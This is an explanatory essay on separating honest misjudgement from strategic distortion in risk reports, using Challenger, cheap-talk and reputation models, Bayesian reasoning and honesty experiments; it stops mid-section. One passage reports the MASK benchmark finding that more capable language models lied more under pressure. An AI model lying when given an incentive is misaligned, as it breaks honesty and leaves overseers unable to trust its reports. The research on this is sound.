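# How to tell honest error from deliberate distortion in subordinates' risk assessments

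## What separates an honest mistake from a distorted report

People who decide whether to accept a risk have seldom estimated it themselves. A minister who approves a railway, an official who clears a rocket for launch and an executive who releases a new AI model all rely on figures that engineers or analysts produced and managers passed up. When a figure turns out to be badly wrong, the people behind it may have misjudged the risk, or they may have judged it one way and reported it another, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

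After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he compared several estimates of the chance that the main engines would make a mission fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman gave two possible reasons for the managers' number and did not choose between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that the money kept coming, or they may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean that they and their own engineers had hardly been communicating.

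### Belief, report and outcome

The reporter is the person or team that passes an estimate up the chain of command. The reporter's belief is what they privately think the risk is, the report is the estimate they pass on, and the outcome is what then happens. A single outcome is weak evidence about the risk, since a rocket with a 5% chance of failing will still fly safely nineteen times in twenty. Estimating the true risk usually requires a long record. For example, Feynman cites a range safety officer who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25.

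Given a true risk to compare against, the total error splits in two:

report − truth = (belief − truth) + (report − belief)

Suppose the true risk of failure is 5%, the team believes it is 2%, and the team reports 1%. The report is four percentage points too low. Three of those points are sincere error, because the team would have been wrong by that much even if it had reported exactly what it believed. The remaining point is strategic distortion, because the team knowingly reported a lower risk than it believed, to influence the recipient or protect itself.

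*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) builds a probabilistic model on the same distinction, with one term for a project manager's mistakes in judging the project's status ("error") and another for the manager's tendency to report a better status than the one they perceive ("bias"). In the model, the gap between true and reported status depended heavily on bias. The article leaves it to later field studies to measure error and bias in real organisations. It uses "distortion" for the two combined, but the word is more useful for bias alone, because only bias involves reporting something the manager does not believe.

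Researchers who study AI systems face the same problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models lie, and argued that many supposed tests of honesty only measured how much a model knew. The researchers asked each model factual questions several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They then compared that belief with what the model stated when a prompt gave it a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). Whether such models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, and the result does not carry over to engineers, but it is a clear example of honest error shrinking while deliberate distortion grows.

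Error and distortion can also cancel out. If the true risk is 5%, a team that believes it is 2% but reports 5%, hoping for another month of testing, has reported the right number dishonestly. Similarly, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* says that the most accurate status reports on software projects come from pessimists, whose negative bias offsets their mistakes in assessing the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* says the dictionary definition of lying is too narrow because it requires the statement to be false. The most commonly accepted alternative requires only that the speaker believe the statement is false and intend to deceive the hearer about it. So whether a report proves right or wrong doesn't settle whether its author was honest.

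The formula treats a belief as a single number, but an uncertain person may not have one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, lists several ways someone unsure of a quantity can interpret a question about it. They can give their best guess, their probability for each possible value, or their expected value. These can differ a lot. Suppose the team thinks there is an 80% chance that the failure rate is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 6%. Its best guess is 1%, but its expected value is 2% (0.8 × 1 plus 0.2 × 6). If the team reports 1% when the leader wanted the expected value, the one-point gap may come from honestly answering a different question. A leader should find out which question the reporter was answering before accusing anyone of distortion.

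### When interests shape the belief

Motivated reasoning falls between an honest mistake and deliberate distortion. A subordinate sincerely reports what they believe, but their interests have biased that belief without their noticing.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed considerable evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want to reach. She added that they can do this only when they can build justifications that seem reasonable. Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, likewise argue that people reason their way to the beliefs they want rather than simply adopting them. This makes a bad estimate harder to investigate, because a person with a motivated belief will have arguments for it that look like ordinary engineering.

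Feynman describes an earlier shuttle flight on which hot gas eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket to a depth of a third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a seal in a cutting test had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign of something nobody understood, and its depth was no evidence of safety. He thought the officials had "fooled themselves". He may well be right, but he was judging from how they argued with one another, and someone who knew the argument was bad could have made it in the same words.

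The formula can take a further term. Imagine the belief that the same team would have formed from the same evidence with nothing at stake, and suppose that this disinterested belief is 4%. The four missing points then fall into three parts:

| Part of the error | From | To | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misjudgement | 5% (truth) | 4% (disinterested belief) | 1 |
| Motivated reasoning | 4% (disinterested belief) | 2% (actual belief) | 2 |
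| Strategic distortion | 2% (actual belief) | 1% (report) | 1 |

Nobody can observe the 4%. The team cannot supply it either, since it does not know that its belief has moved.

This is why motivated reasoning interferes with every method for telling honest error from deliberate distortion. An investigator who compares estimates with outcomes finds the full four-point gap but can't tell how much of it each cause produced. Removing the team's stake while keeping its information the same might raise the estimate. If this corrects both what the team believes and what it reports, it recovers three points, only one of which was deliberate. Confidential interviews and private messages can at best expose that one deliberate point. The other three look equally innocent, because a team that has talked itself into believing the risk is 2% will also say 2% in private.

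*Truthful AI* (2021), a study of how to build and govern AI systems that do not lie, suggests a way to define a lie without knowing what the speaker was thinking. Under this definition, a falsehood is a lie if, across many similar situations in which the facts or the speaker's knowledge of them were different, the statement would have followed the speaker's advantage closely and the facts hardly at all. But a thoroughly self-deceived person fits this pattern too. The difference between lying and self-deception matters a great deal to a leader thinking of dismissing someone, but it may not matter to one who only wants to know how much weight to put on an estimate, since an estimate that follows the reporter's advantage is worth little whatever the reporter believes.

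### Distortion upwards and downwards

People usually suspect subordinates of playing down a risk to keep a project alive. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has argued this for two decades. In 2003 the *Harvard Business Review* ran an article by Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that blamed overoptimistic business forecasts on a fallacy of judgement. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, replied that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. He and his colleagues had compared technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for bias in transport forecasts and found that the political ones fitted best. The motive he describes is competition for scarce funds, in which a planner who gives honest cost estimates may lose to one who doesn't.

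People also exaggerate risks. An engineer may want another round of tests, and an analyst may remember what happened to the last person who missed a disaster. A high estimate protects the person who gave it, since few superiors punish a warning that came to nothing. Budgets are another motive. Miller and Moe discuss the economist William Niskanen's influential theory of bureaucracy, in which public agencies have an incentive to expand and secure budgets above the socially optimal level. Applying this theory to risk estimates is an inference, but a small one, because a unit that exists to guard against a danger does better when its superiors think the danger is large.

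People reporting on their own projects seem to slant their reports toward optimism more often than pessimism. Among software managers, optimism is more than twice as common, according to an article Kelly quotes in *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*. There is little reason to expect the same ratio from a safety department. The same person can understate a technical risk to keep a project alive and, in the same week, overstate the risk of delay to get the deadline moved. A leader needs to ask what this reporter stood to gain from this figure.

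A reporter can add a safety margin honestly by declaring it, as an engineer does when she writes "we think 2%, plan for 5%". If she writes only "5%", the leader takes the padded figure for her estimate and may add a second margin.

### Small edits across many levels

In a large organisation, an estimate passes through several people, and modest edits compound. If four levels of management each cut a 5% estimate by 20%, it falls to 4%, then 3.2%, then 2.56%, and finally 2.05%, less than half the original. Yet the largest cut was one percentage point and the last was about half a point. Each manager could probably defend theirs by saying that the engineers always pad their estimates, that a fix is on the way, or that 2.56% is false precision. If each level instead added 20%, the 5% estimate would reach the top as more than 10%.

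Information gets lost on the way up even when nobody wants to distort it. The economist Anthony Downs, in a passage cited by the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*, points out that when many officials in turn each condense a message a little, the final version differs greatly from the original. In the experiments behind *Lost in Transmission* (2024), researchers paid participants to listen to recorded economic forecasts and pass them on accurately by voice message. Information about how reliable a forecast was disappeared more than twice as fast as information about its level. In a risk assessment, "about 2%, though we have only run the test twice" can reach the leader as "about 2%", which is misleading even though nobody lied.

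If three analysts all rely on one engineer's data, a manager who hears three matching estimates has less evidence than it seems. *Loss of Information in Feedforward Social Networks* proves that in some networks, even fully rational people who know exactly who talked to whom cannot undo this kind of double counting, so estimates get worse from layer to layer. It also proves that such networks can amplify one person's bias in later layers.

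Motives then add to the loss. Programmers call this "green shifting", which a writer in the software magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as the tendency of written status reports to look better with each political filter they pass through. This is a practitioner's observation, not backed by measurement. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm*, remarked that little was known about how a company's hierarchy affects its managers' willingness to pass information upwards at all. A manager who withholds a bad estimate can leave the leader worse informed than one who softens it.

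Small edits cannot explain the shuttle estimate. If each level of management cut the estimated risk by 20%, it would take about 26 levels to go from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000. Somebody must have replaced the number outright or reached it by another route. Feynman found a sign of another route in a NASA safety study, which held that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0" and relied on engineering judgement instead of failure statistics.

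### Why a leader needs to know which it was

Training, better data and comparison with outside cases reduce honest error. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team ignored these facts and finished after eight years. Outside comparison can correct an honest error if someone acts on it.

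Flyvbjerg turns this into a procedure. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. His claim that this bypasses deliberate distortion as well as optimism seems too strong, because somebody has to choose the comparison cases, and a reporter who wants a low figure will choose favorable ones. NASA officials did something similar when they set aside the record of earlier rockets on the grounds that those had carried no crew.

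A leader needs different tools against distortion: rewards that do not depend on the answer, protection for people who bring bad news, and sanctions for those who knowingly misreport. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) offers a rule of thumb for deciding which set to use first. It proposes that bias is mostly cognitive in small projects that get no attention from the top and mostly political in big strategic ones, where cognitive bias is probably present too. This is a sensible starting guess, but it cannot settle a particular case, because the pressure that gives people a reason to misreport a risk also gives them a reason to believe what they report.

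The wrong remedy can do harm. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and a team believes it is 2% but reports 1%. After an excellent course in risk analysis, the team believes 5%. If it still reports 1%, the total error is still four points, but all of it is now deliberate, and the leader trusts the team more because of the course. Punishing a team for an honest mistake also does harm, because its members learn to pad their next estimate or keep quiet.

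California's lawmakers faced this problem in writing *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which forbids developers of the largest AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an amendment narrowed the ban by exempting statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company whose staff had talked themselves into a low estimate would be acting in good faith, but its statement could still be unreasonable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* still expected companies to respond by avoiding the subject. That is a guess, and the law limits the room for silence, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They remain free to say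 less in interviews.

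## What theory says a distorted report should look like

Economists would also expect an adviser whose interests differ from the leader's to say less. Their models cover advisers who want a different decision than the leader does, those who want to agree with the leader, and those who want to look competent. Each motive should produce its own pattern in the reports, but honest advisers can produce all of these patterns too.

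### Reporters who want a different decision

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender who passes a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Sending the message carries no direct penalty and the receiver can't check it, so economists call it cheap talk. Most risk estimates that go up a chain of command are cheap talk, at least when they arrive.

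A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the standard case. The state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It could be the amount of extra testing a product needs, where 0 is none and 1 is a full year. The leader wants to order exactly that amount, and her loss is the square of the difference between what she orders and what the product needs. The engineer knows the number, but he is more cautious and always wants 1/20 more, or about two and a half weeks. His loss is the square of the distance from that higher target. The leader knows he wants the extra 1/20 but does not know the number.

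Full honesty can't last here. If the leader takes the engineer at his word, he will say 0.45 when the right amount is 0.40 and get exactly what he wants. If she subtracts 0.05 from everything he says, he will say 0.50. Any code that lets her work out the exact number also lets him convince her that 0.40 is 0.45.

At the other extreme, the engineer says the same thing whatever he knows, and the leader ignores him and orders 0.5. Economists call this babbling. It is always a possible outcome, because the engineer has no reason to choose his words carefully if the leader ignores them.

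In the intermediate outcomes, the engineer splits the scale into intervals and reports only which one contains the number. Two conditions fix the boundaries. The leader orders the midpoint of the reported interval, since that is her best guess. When the number falls exactly on a boundary, the engineer must be indifferent between reporting the interval above and the one below, or he would misreport numbers just to one side of it.

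Take two neighbouring intervals, the lower of length a and the upper of length b. Their midpoints lie a/2 below the boundary and b/2 above it, so the point halfway between the midpoints is (b − a)/4 above the boundary. The engineer is indifferent only if that point is his own target, which is 1/20 above the boundary. So b − a = 1/5, and every interval must be 1/5 longer than the one below it. With three intervals, the shortest of length L:

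L + (L + 1/5) + (L + 2/5) = 1, which gives L = 2/15

The boundaries therefore fall at 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth interval won't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 6/5. At most three distinct messages survive:

| Message | True amount of testing needed | What the leader orders |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| "Some" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| "A lot" | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

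The engineer stays honest because the reports are vague. When the right amount is 0.40, he wants 0.45. "Some" gets him 0.30 and "a lot" gets him 0.73. Since 0.30 is closer to what he wants, he truthfully says "some".

Three is the maximum number of distinct messages the engineer could send. The general theorem, given in lecture slides from Columbia University, also allows outcomes with any smaller number, so a suspicious leader and a resigned engineer can do worse than they need to. The maximum falls as their interests diverge. An engineer who wanted only 1/100 more could send up to seven distinct messages, while one who wanted at least 1/4 more could send nothing that the leader should believe.

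So conflicting interests make reports vague, but a leader who knows the reporter's bias is not fooled on average. For each message, she orders the average of the true amounts that would lead the engineer to send it. She can still be badly wrong in a single case, since a product that needs the full year gets less than nine months. The engineer suffers too, because his expected loss is about seven times what it would be if he could prove he was telling the truth. Even a biased reporter therefore has a reason to welcome checks.

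The intervals also widen in the direction of the bias. This engineer can be fairly precise when little testing is needed, because that news goes against his interests, but "a lot" covers more than half the scale. For a manager who wants less testing than the leader does, "low risk" is the broad category instead. A distorted report should therefore make fine distinctions among findings the subordinate dislikes and group the ones he likes into a single broad category.

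The engineer says nothing false, though, whereas the distorted figures in the previous section were false. Words have no fixed meaning in cheap talk, so if everyone in a department doubles their figures and the leader halves them, the numbers look terrible but nobody is misled. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews variants of the model in which lying carries a penalty or some recipients are credulous. In those variants words keep their ordinary meaning, so reporters can exaggerate. Real organisations surely have some credulous recipients.

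Leaders may also not know whether a reporter is biased. Blume and colleagues describe a variant by Morgan and Stocken in which the sender might want a higher decision than the receiver does, or might want exactly what the receiver wants. An unbiased sender can then reveal low values exactly, but not high ones. For example, an unbiased engineer who finds that a product needs a year of testing can't convey that estimate precisely, because a colleague biased toward more testing would have said much the same.

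### Subordinates who want to agree with the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled workers who care about their evaluations. A firm wants its staff to work hard at finding things out, but often it can judge their findings only by asking a supervisor, who compares the worker's report with her own information. Two careful people will usually reach similar conclusions because both are close to the truth, so paying workers for agreeing with the supervisor rewards effort, but it also rewards guessing what she thinks.

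Suppose an analyst's tests indicate a failure rate of 5%, but she has heard that her boss thinks it is 1%. If her bonus depends on matching the boss's figure, she should report her best guess of that figure. If she gives equal weight to her tests and the rumour, she reports 3%. If she had heard that he thinks 9%, she would report 7% from the same tests. If he had kept his opinion to himself, she would have only her tests to go on and would report 5%.

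Distorted reports follow the boss's known opinion, up or down, and change when that opinion changes, even without new evidence. A leader who thinks a risk is 1% and hears 3% may well take the report as partial support for his estimate, even though it partly reflects his own opinion.

Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz disagree. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get both effort and truthful reports. Their result applies to the best contract a firm could write, not to a manager who simply promotes people who agree with him.

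### Reporters who want to look able

Reporters may also worry about what an estimate reveals about their own ability. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes copy other managers' investment decisions and ignore substantial information of their own. This can be rational for a manager worried about his reputation in the job market.

In the model that Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) describe in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, managers are either smart or dumb, and they don't know which. A smart manager's information helps predict whether the investment will pay off, and a dumb manager's is noise. The market observes each manager's decision and the investment's outcome, then revises its opinion of the manager.

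The same logic applies to two analysts who assess a component one after the other. Both start out 55% confident that it is sound, and their tests are equally reliable. The first analyst's test is favourable and she says "sound". The second analyst's test is unfavourable. The two results cancel, which puts him back at 55%. He will look best if he turns out to be right, and the component is still more likely to be sound than not, so he says "sound". Any later analyst who understands his reasoning learns nothing from his answer and faces the same choice. The leader may therefore hear ten analysts agree when their reports reflect the result of only one test.

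Scharfstein and Stein thought managers would herd only if smart managers made the same mistakes, so that disagreeing with a colleague would suggest that somebody was dumb. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this condition is needed only in a special case, which in the symmetric version of the model is when the odds start exactly even. Herding can therefore occur in more situations than Scharfstein and Stein thought.

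Most risk reports contain a number rather than a vote. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) prove that an expert who wants to look accurate generally does better by misreporting her number. Suppose that similar components fail 2% of the time and that an engineer's tests on a new one point to 10%. She gives the two figures equal weight and believes the failure rate is 6%. The leader has asked for her test result and will later judge her by how close it came to the failure rate in service, so she does best to say that the tests showed 6%. The leader, who thinks this is the raw test result, averages it with the usual 2% and plans for 4%.

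Experts shade their reports towards what everyone already expects because an extreme finding looks like the product of bad information. A leader who recognises the shading still can't undo it completely, for the same reason that he can't subtract a cautious engineer's bias. In *Professional Advice* (1999), an earlier version of the work, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that at best an expert can credibly say whether the risk is higher or lower than people thought, but not by how much.

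Experts can also shade their reports the other way. They want to exaggerate if they know how good they are and the leader expects their overall estimate rather than their raw finding. Able experts tend to hold more extreme views, so reporting an extreme view makes an expert look able. A leader therefore needs to know whether he asked for an estimate or a finding before he can tell which way the wish to look able would bias the report.

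An expert who cares only about being proved right will not warn her leader of a rare disaster, even when she has seen signs of it. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2%, and her information points the right way 80% of the time. A warning sign raises the chance to about 7.5%, but if she raises the alarm, there is still a better than 92% chance that nothing will happen and she will look wrong. She will therefore say "safe" either way, and the leader will never hear that the risk has nearly quadrupled. In the two-outcome version of the 2006 model, an expert this accurate can be honest only when the initial chance is between 20% and 80%, and most risks that leaders worry about are far below that range. The incentive reverses where superiors forgive false alarms and punish missed disasters, which is often the case if the previous section is right.

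### Why one wrong report settles nothing

A leader who compares a wrong report with the outcome sees only the total error, which could come from honest misjudgement, distortion or any mixture of the two. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that no analysis of the same data can separate the explanations.

More reports of the same kind don't help distinguish honest error from deliberate distortion. A hundred reports that are each four points too low show very precisely how far off the team's estimates are, but not how much of that gap the team knew about.

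The patterns from the models look more promising, but each has an innocent explanation:

| Reporter's motive | Pattern in the reports | How honest reporters could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a different decision | Vague, especially about news that suits the reporter | The evidence really is thin there |
| Wants to agree with the boss | Estimates follow the boss's known opinion | The boss knows something, and the reporter sensibly takes account of it |
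| Wants to look able | Estimates cluster together or stay close to what everyone expects | The reporters share the same data, or rightly give weight to past experience |

The second analyst, at 55%, would have said "sound" even if he cared nothing for his career, provided the leader had asked for a single best guess. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this honest behaviour statistical herding, and they show that in simple cases of this kind it is identical to herding driven by career concerns.

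Their own theory has the identification problem too. A direct test would check whether an expert's private information still helps to predict the outcome after the analyst has accounted for the expert's report. If it does, the expert left something out. But the test requires the private information, which they write is "rarely available". Statisticians have devised indirect tests that need only a record of forecasts and outcomes. Even the direct test would not prove intent, since an expert can leave out a fact without realizing that it matters.

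Two kinds of evidence can help distinguish error from distortion. The first is a sign, from outside the report, of what the reporter believed. If a team reports a 1% failure rate but orders spare parts that same week on the assumption of 4%, the gap suggests about three percentage points of distortion. This evidence is useful only if it wasn't subject to the pressure that acted on the report. A memo written with a future inquiry in mind doesn't qualify, because its author may have distorted it too.

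The other is a change in incentives while the information stays the same. If a team says 1% while its bonus depends on a launch, and 3% after the firm cancels the bonus, with nothing new learned about the risk, the bonus probably lowered the first estimate by two points. This measures only the difference between the two situations, so it misses any shading to please the same boss in both. Some of the two points may also have been motivated reasoning rather than deliberate distortion. In practice, incentives seldom change alone, since a firm often cancels a bonus in the same month it gets bad news.

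### How far a finding should move a leader

Evidence of either kind usually shifts the odds without settling the matter, and a standard calculation gives the size of the shift. Suppose that, in a leader's experience, one in five badly wrong estimates involved deliberate distortion. An investigator finds a private note in which the team gave a higher figure than it reported. Honest teams sometimes leave such notes too, perhaps because they later changed their minds. If such notes turn up in 60% of distorted cases and 20% of honest ones, the note is three times as likely under distortion, which means the likelihood ratio is three.

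Out of 100 cases, 20 are distorted, and 12 of those have a note. The other 80 are honest, and 16 of those have a note. So 12 of the 28 cases with a note are distorted, or 43%. A note should therefore raise the leader's estimate of the chance of distortion from 20% to 43%, but the team is still more likely to be honest than not.

The calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

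A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 4, which is 43%. Suppose the investigator also learns that the team's estimate rose when its bonus ended, and that this too is three times as likely under distortion. If the two findings are independent, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. That might justify having someone else make the estimate. It would be a poor basis for firing anyone, because nearly a third of the teams in this position would be honest.

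The starting figure matters as much as the findings do:

| Probability of distortion at the start | After one finding | After two independent findings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |

Finding no note is also evidence. With the same figures, 8 of the 20 distorted cases and 64 of the 80 honest ones have no note, so an investigator who searches properly and finds none should lower the probability of distortion from 20% to 11%.

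People tend to get the likelihood ratio wrong by asking only how well a finding fits with deliberate distortion. A finding that turns up in 60% of distorted cases is nearly worthless if it also turns up in 50% of honest ones, because the ratio is then 1.2 and the probability of distortion rises only from 20% to 23%. The hard part is estimating how often honest teams, including self-deceived ones, produce findings that suggest distortion.

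Multiplying the ratios works only if the findings are independent, meaning that among honest teams, having one finding makes the other no more likely, and the same holds among distorting teams. Suppose the second finding is a colleague who remembers the team privately saying 4%. If he remembers it because he read the note, his testimony adds nothing and the probability should stay at 43%. A leader who multiplies by three again counts the note twice and wrongly arrives at 69%.

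Partial overlap is more common and harder to spot. Suppose the colleague heard the same early discussion that produced the note. Taken alone, testimony like his might still be three times as likely if the report was distorted as if it was honest. But suppose that, among cases that already have a note, such testimony turns up in 90% of the distorted ones and 60% of the honest ones. It is then only 1.5 times as likely under distortion, and it raises the probability of distortion to 53%. A private note and a response to a cancelled bonus make a better pair than two messages from the same email thread, because fewer innocent explanations would produce both.

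Investigators can also create the problem by running checks until a team fails one. Suppose there are ten independent checks, and an honest team fails each one 20% of the time while a distorting team fails each one 60% of the time. An honest team has an 89% chance of failing at least one. If the investigator reports a failed check without saying how many were run, a leader who starts with a 20% estimate that the team is distorting and treats the failure as three-to-one evidence will raise her estimate to 43%. The correct estimate is about 22%.

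## What experiments show when the true belief is known

An experimenter can arrange to know what a participant believes, whereas anyone investigating a real report has to infer what its author believed. If she tells a participant that a project will cost $50 and he reports $60, he has knowingly added $10. If the question calls for his own judgement, she can ask for the estimate twice, once for an official report and once in private with a payment for accuracy, and treat the private answer as his belief. Ren and colleagues tested language models in a similar way, using neutral questions instead of the payment.

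### Padding a cost that only the reporter knows

Accounting researchers have run the simplest version of these experiments for decades. *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (Douthit and Stevens, 2015) describes the usual set-up. A superior and a subordinate both know what a project will earn and the range of possible costs, but only the subordinate learns the actual cost. He then proposes a budget. If the superior funds the project, she keeps whatever it earns above the budget, and he keeps the difference between the budget and the actual cost, which accountants call slack. They play once and she never learns the actual cost, so he cannot get caught.

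Suppose the cost could be anything from $40 to $80 and turns out to be $50. An honest subordinate asks for $50 and keeps nothing. One who cares only about money asks for $80 and keeps the extra $30, which is what traditional economic theory predicts everyone will do.

Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001) tested that prediction in three experiments in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* and found it was wrong. Participants often gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly, like a subordinate who asks for $60 when he could have had $80. They generally did not lie more when lying paid more. Partial lies are hard for a leader to identify because a figure padded by a third of the possible amount looks much like an ordinary mistake.

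The subordinate who asks for $60 may not care about honesty, though, and may simply think the superior deserves a decent share. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) separated the two motives by changing only the wording of the proposal. Some subordinates had to state what the project cost, so padding meant lying, while others proposed a split of the profit and made no factual claim. When the subordinate had the final say, those who had to state a cost took less slack, so honesty did matter. When the superior could reject the proposal, the wording made no difference. Answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggested that subordinates then saw the exchange as a negotiation and an inflated figure as an opening bid.

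Most real superiors can reject a budget, so this result cast doubt on relying on honesty in practice. Douthit and Stevens reran the experiment with two changes. When they hid the superior's pay from the subordinate, which made it harder to think about fair shares, requiring the subordinate to state a cost once again greatly reduced slack, even though the superior could reject the proposal. The effect also stayed strong when the superior set the subordinate's salary. It was only marginal when the subordinate could see the superior's pay. So people in the same position pad more or less depending on whether they think they are stating a fact or making an offer. A leader who haggles over risk estimates probably teaches her staff to treat them as offers.

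Colleagues also affect how honestly people report. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when colleagues shared the gain from padding. They had predicted this on the theory that a shared benefit makes a lie easier to justify. An engineer who understates a risk to save his team's project also shares the gain with colleagues. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* found that participants reported less truthfully when they had stronger incentive pay and more truthfully when they had honest peers, while the effectiveness of the audit made no significant difference.

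### Wanting to look honest

Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens (2019), in *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward?*, doubted that honesty explained much of managers' behavior. In their game, an investor could entrust money to a manager, who privately saw the production costs, chose his own pay and returned the rest. Some managers sent a report that showed only the amount returned. Others sent an automatically accurate breakdown of costs and pay, and a third group wrote the breakdown themselves.

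In one experiment, managers returned more money when the breakdown was automatically accurate. When they wrote it themselves, they returned no more than managers who gave no breakdown, and they relabelled some of their pay as production costs. The relabelling earned them nothing extra because they had already taken the money, and everyone was anonymous, so they did it to look better to a stranger. In a second experiment, managers could avoid lying by choosing the report without a breakdown, but about 70% chose the breakdown, and most of these then manipulated it.

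On average, the managers did not consider the relabelling dishonest, while the investors did. The managers knew the true costs and reported different ones, which is strategic distortion. So a reporter who sincerely denies being dishonest may only mean that he doesn't consider what he did dishonest. An investigator learns more by asking the reporter which figure he believed at the time than by asking whether he was honest.

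Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 experimental studies of people who could misreport private information for money, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. Reporting a one pays $1, a two pays $2 and so on up to $5 for a five, while a six pays nothing. Honest participants would earn $2.50 on average, and participants who always reported a five would earn $5. Across the pooled studies, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, so in this example they would earn about $3.13 on average. Raising the maximum payment from a few cents to about $50 made little difference.

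The experimenter can use the odds of a fair die to estimate how many participants lied, but not which ones. If 35% report a five, when a fair die should give about 17%, then roughly half of the fives are false. Some studies of this kind also find too many fours. A five pays more, so participants who falsely claimed a four probably wanted some of the gain without looking like liars. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to compare explanations and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

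*Honest Lies* suggests that more people care about appearing honest than about being honest. Participants in its experiment predicted die rolls, earned more for accurate predictions, and then reported the rolls themselves. Somebody willing to cheat could have earned the most by making a bold prediction and reporting rolls to match. Few did this. Participants instead made predictions that looked honest, and many then lied about the rolls. The paper reports that 95% gave up some money to appear honest, but only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. After making an honest-looking prediction, the cheaters cheated as much as they could. Similarly, a team in a company might forecast how many failures its product will have and also decide what counts as a failure. Even if its forecasts are sensible, its record of accuracy may be worthless because the team can count failures to match the forecast.

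### Keeping quiet about bad news

A subordinate can also leave the leader misinformed by saying nothing. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) gave participants a message telling a stranger to call home about either good or bad news. Participants were less willing to pass on the bad news. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* says they had tried to rule out other influences, including any relationship between the two people and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Participants therefore held back even though they had little to fear from the stranger.

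Later experiments found the effect in other circumstances. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities and counted how many reached the addressee. Finders forwarded more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 165 pairs of women showed the effect whether they were close friends or strangers.

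Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. The results with friends and strangers better fit the explanation that messengers worry about how they will look. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 people were just as reluctant by email or text message as face to face, which fits better with a private fear of upsetting the recipient. A leader who promises never to punish the messenger removes one reason for silence, but the promise doesn't help a subordinate who is embarrassed or feels sorry for the leader.

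None of these experiments involved a risk estimate, and in most of them the news did not concern the messenger's own work. They show that people withhold bad news even without a career reason. An investigator who finds that an engineer delayed a warning for two weeks should therefore be slow to infer a plan to deceive.

### When the private estimate is biased too

In all these experiments the reporter knew the right answer, but most risk estimates call for judgement, so motivated reasoning can affect them. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of people negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a road accident as plaintiff and defendant. Both read the same testimony. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, so exaggerating could only cost them money.

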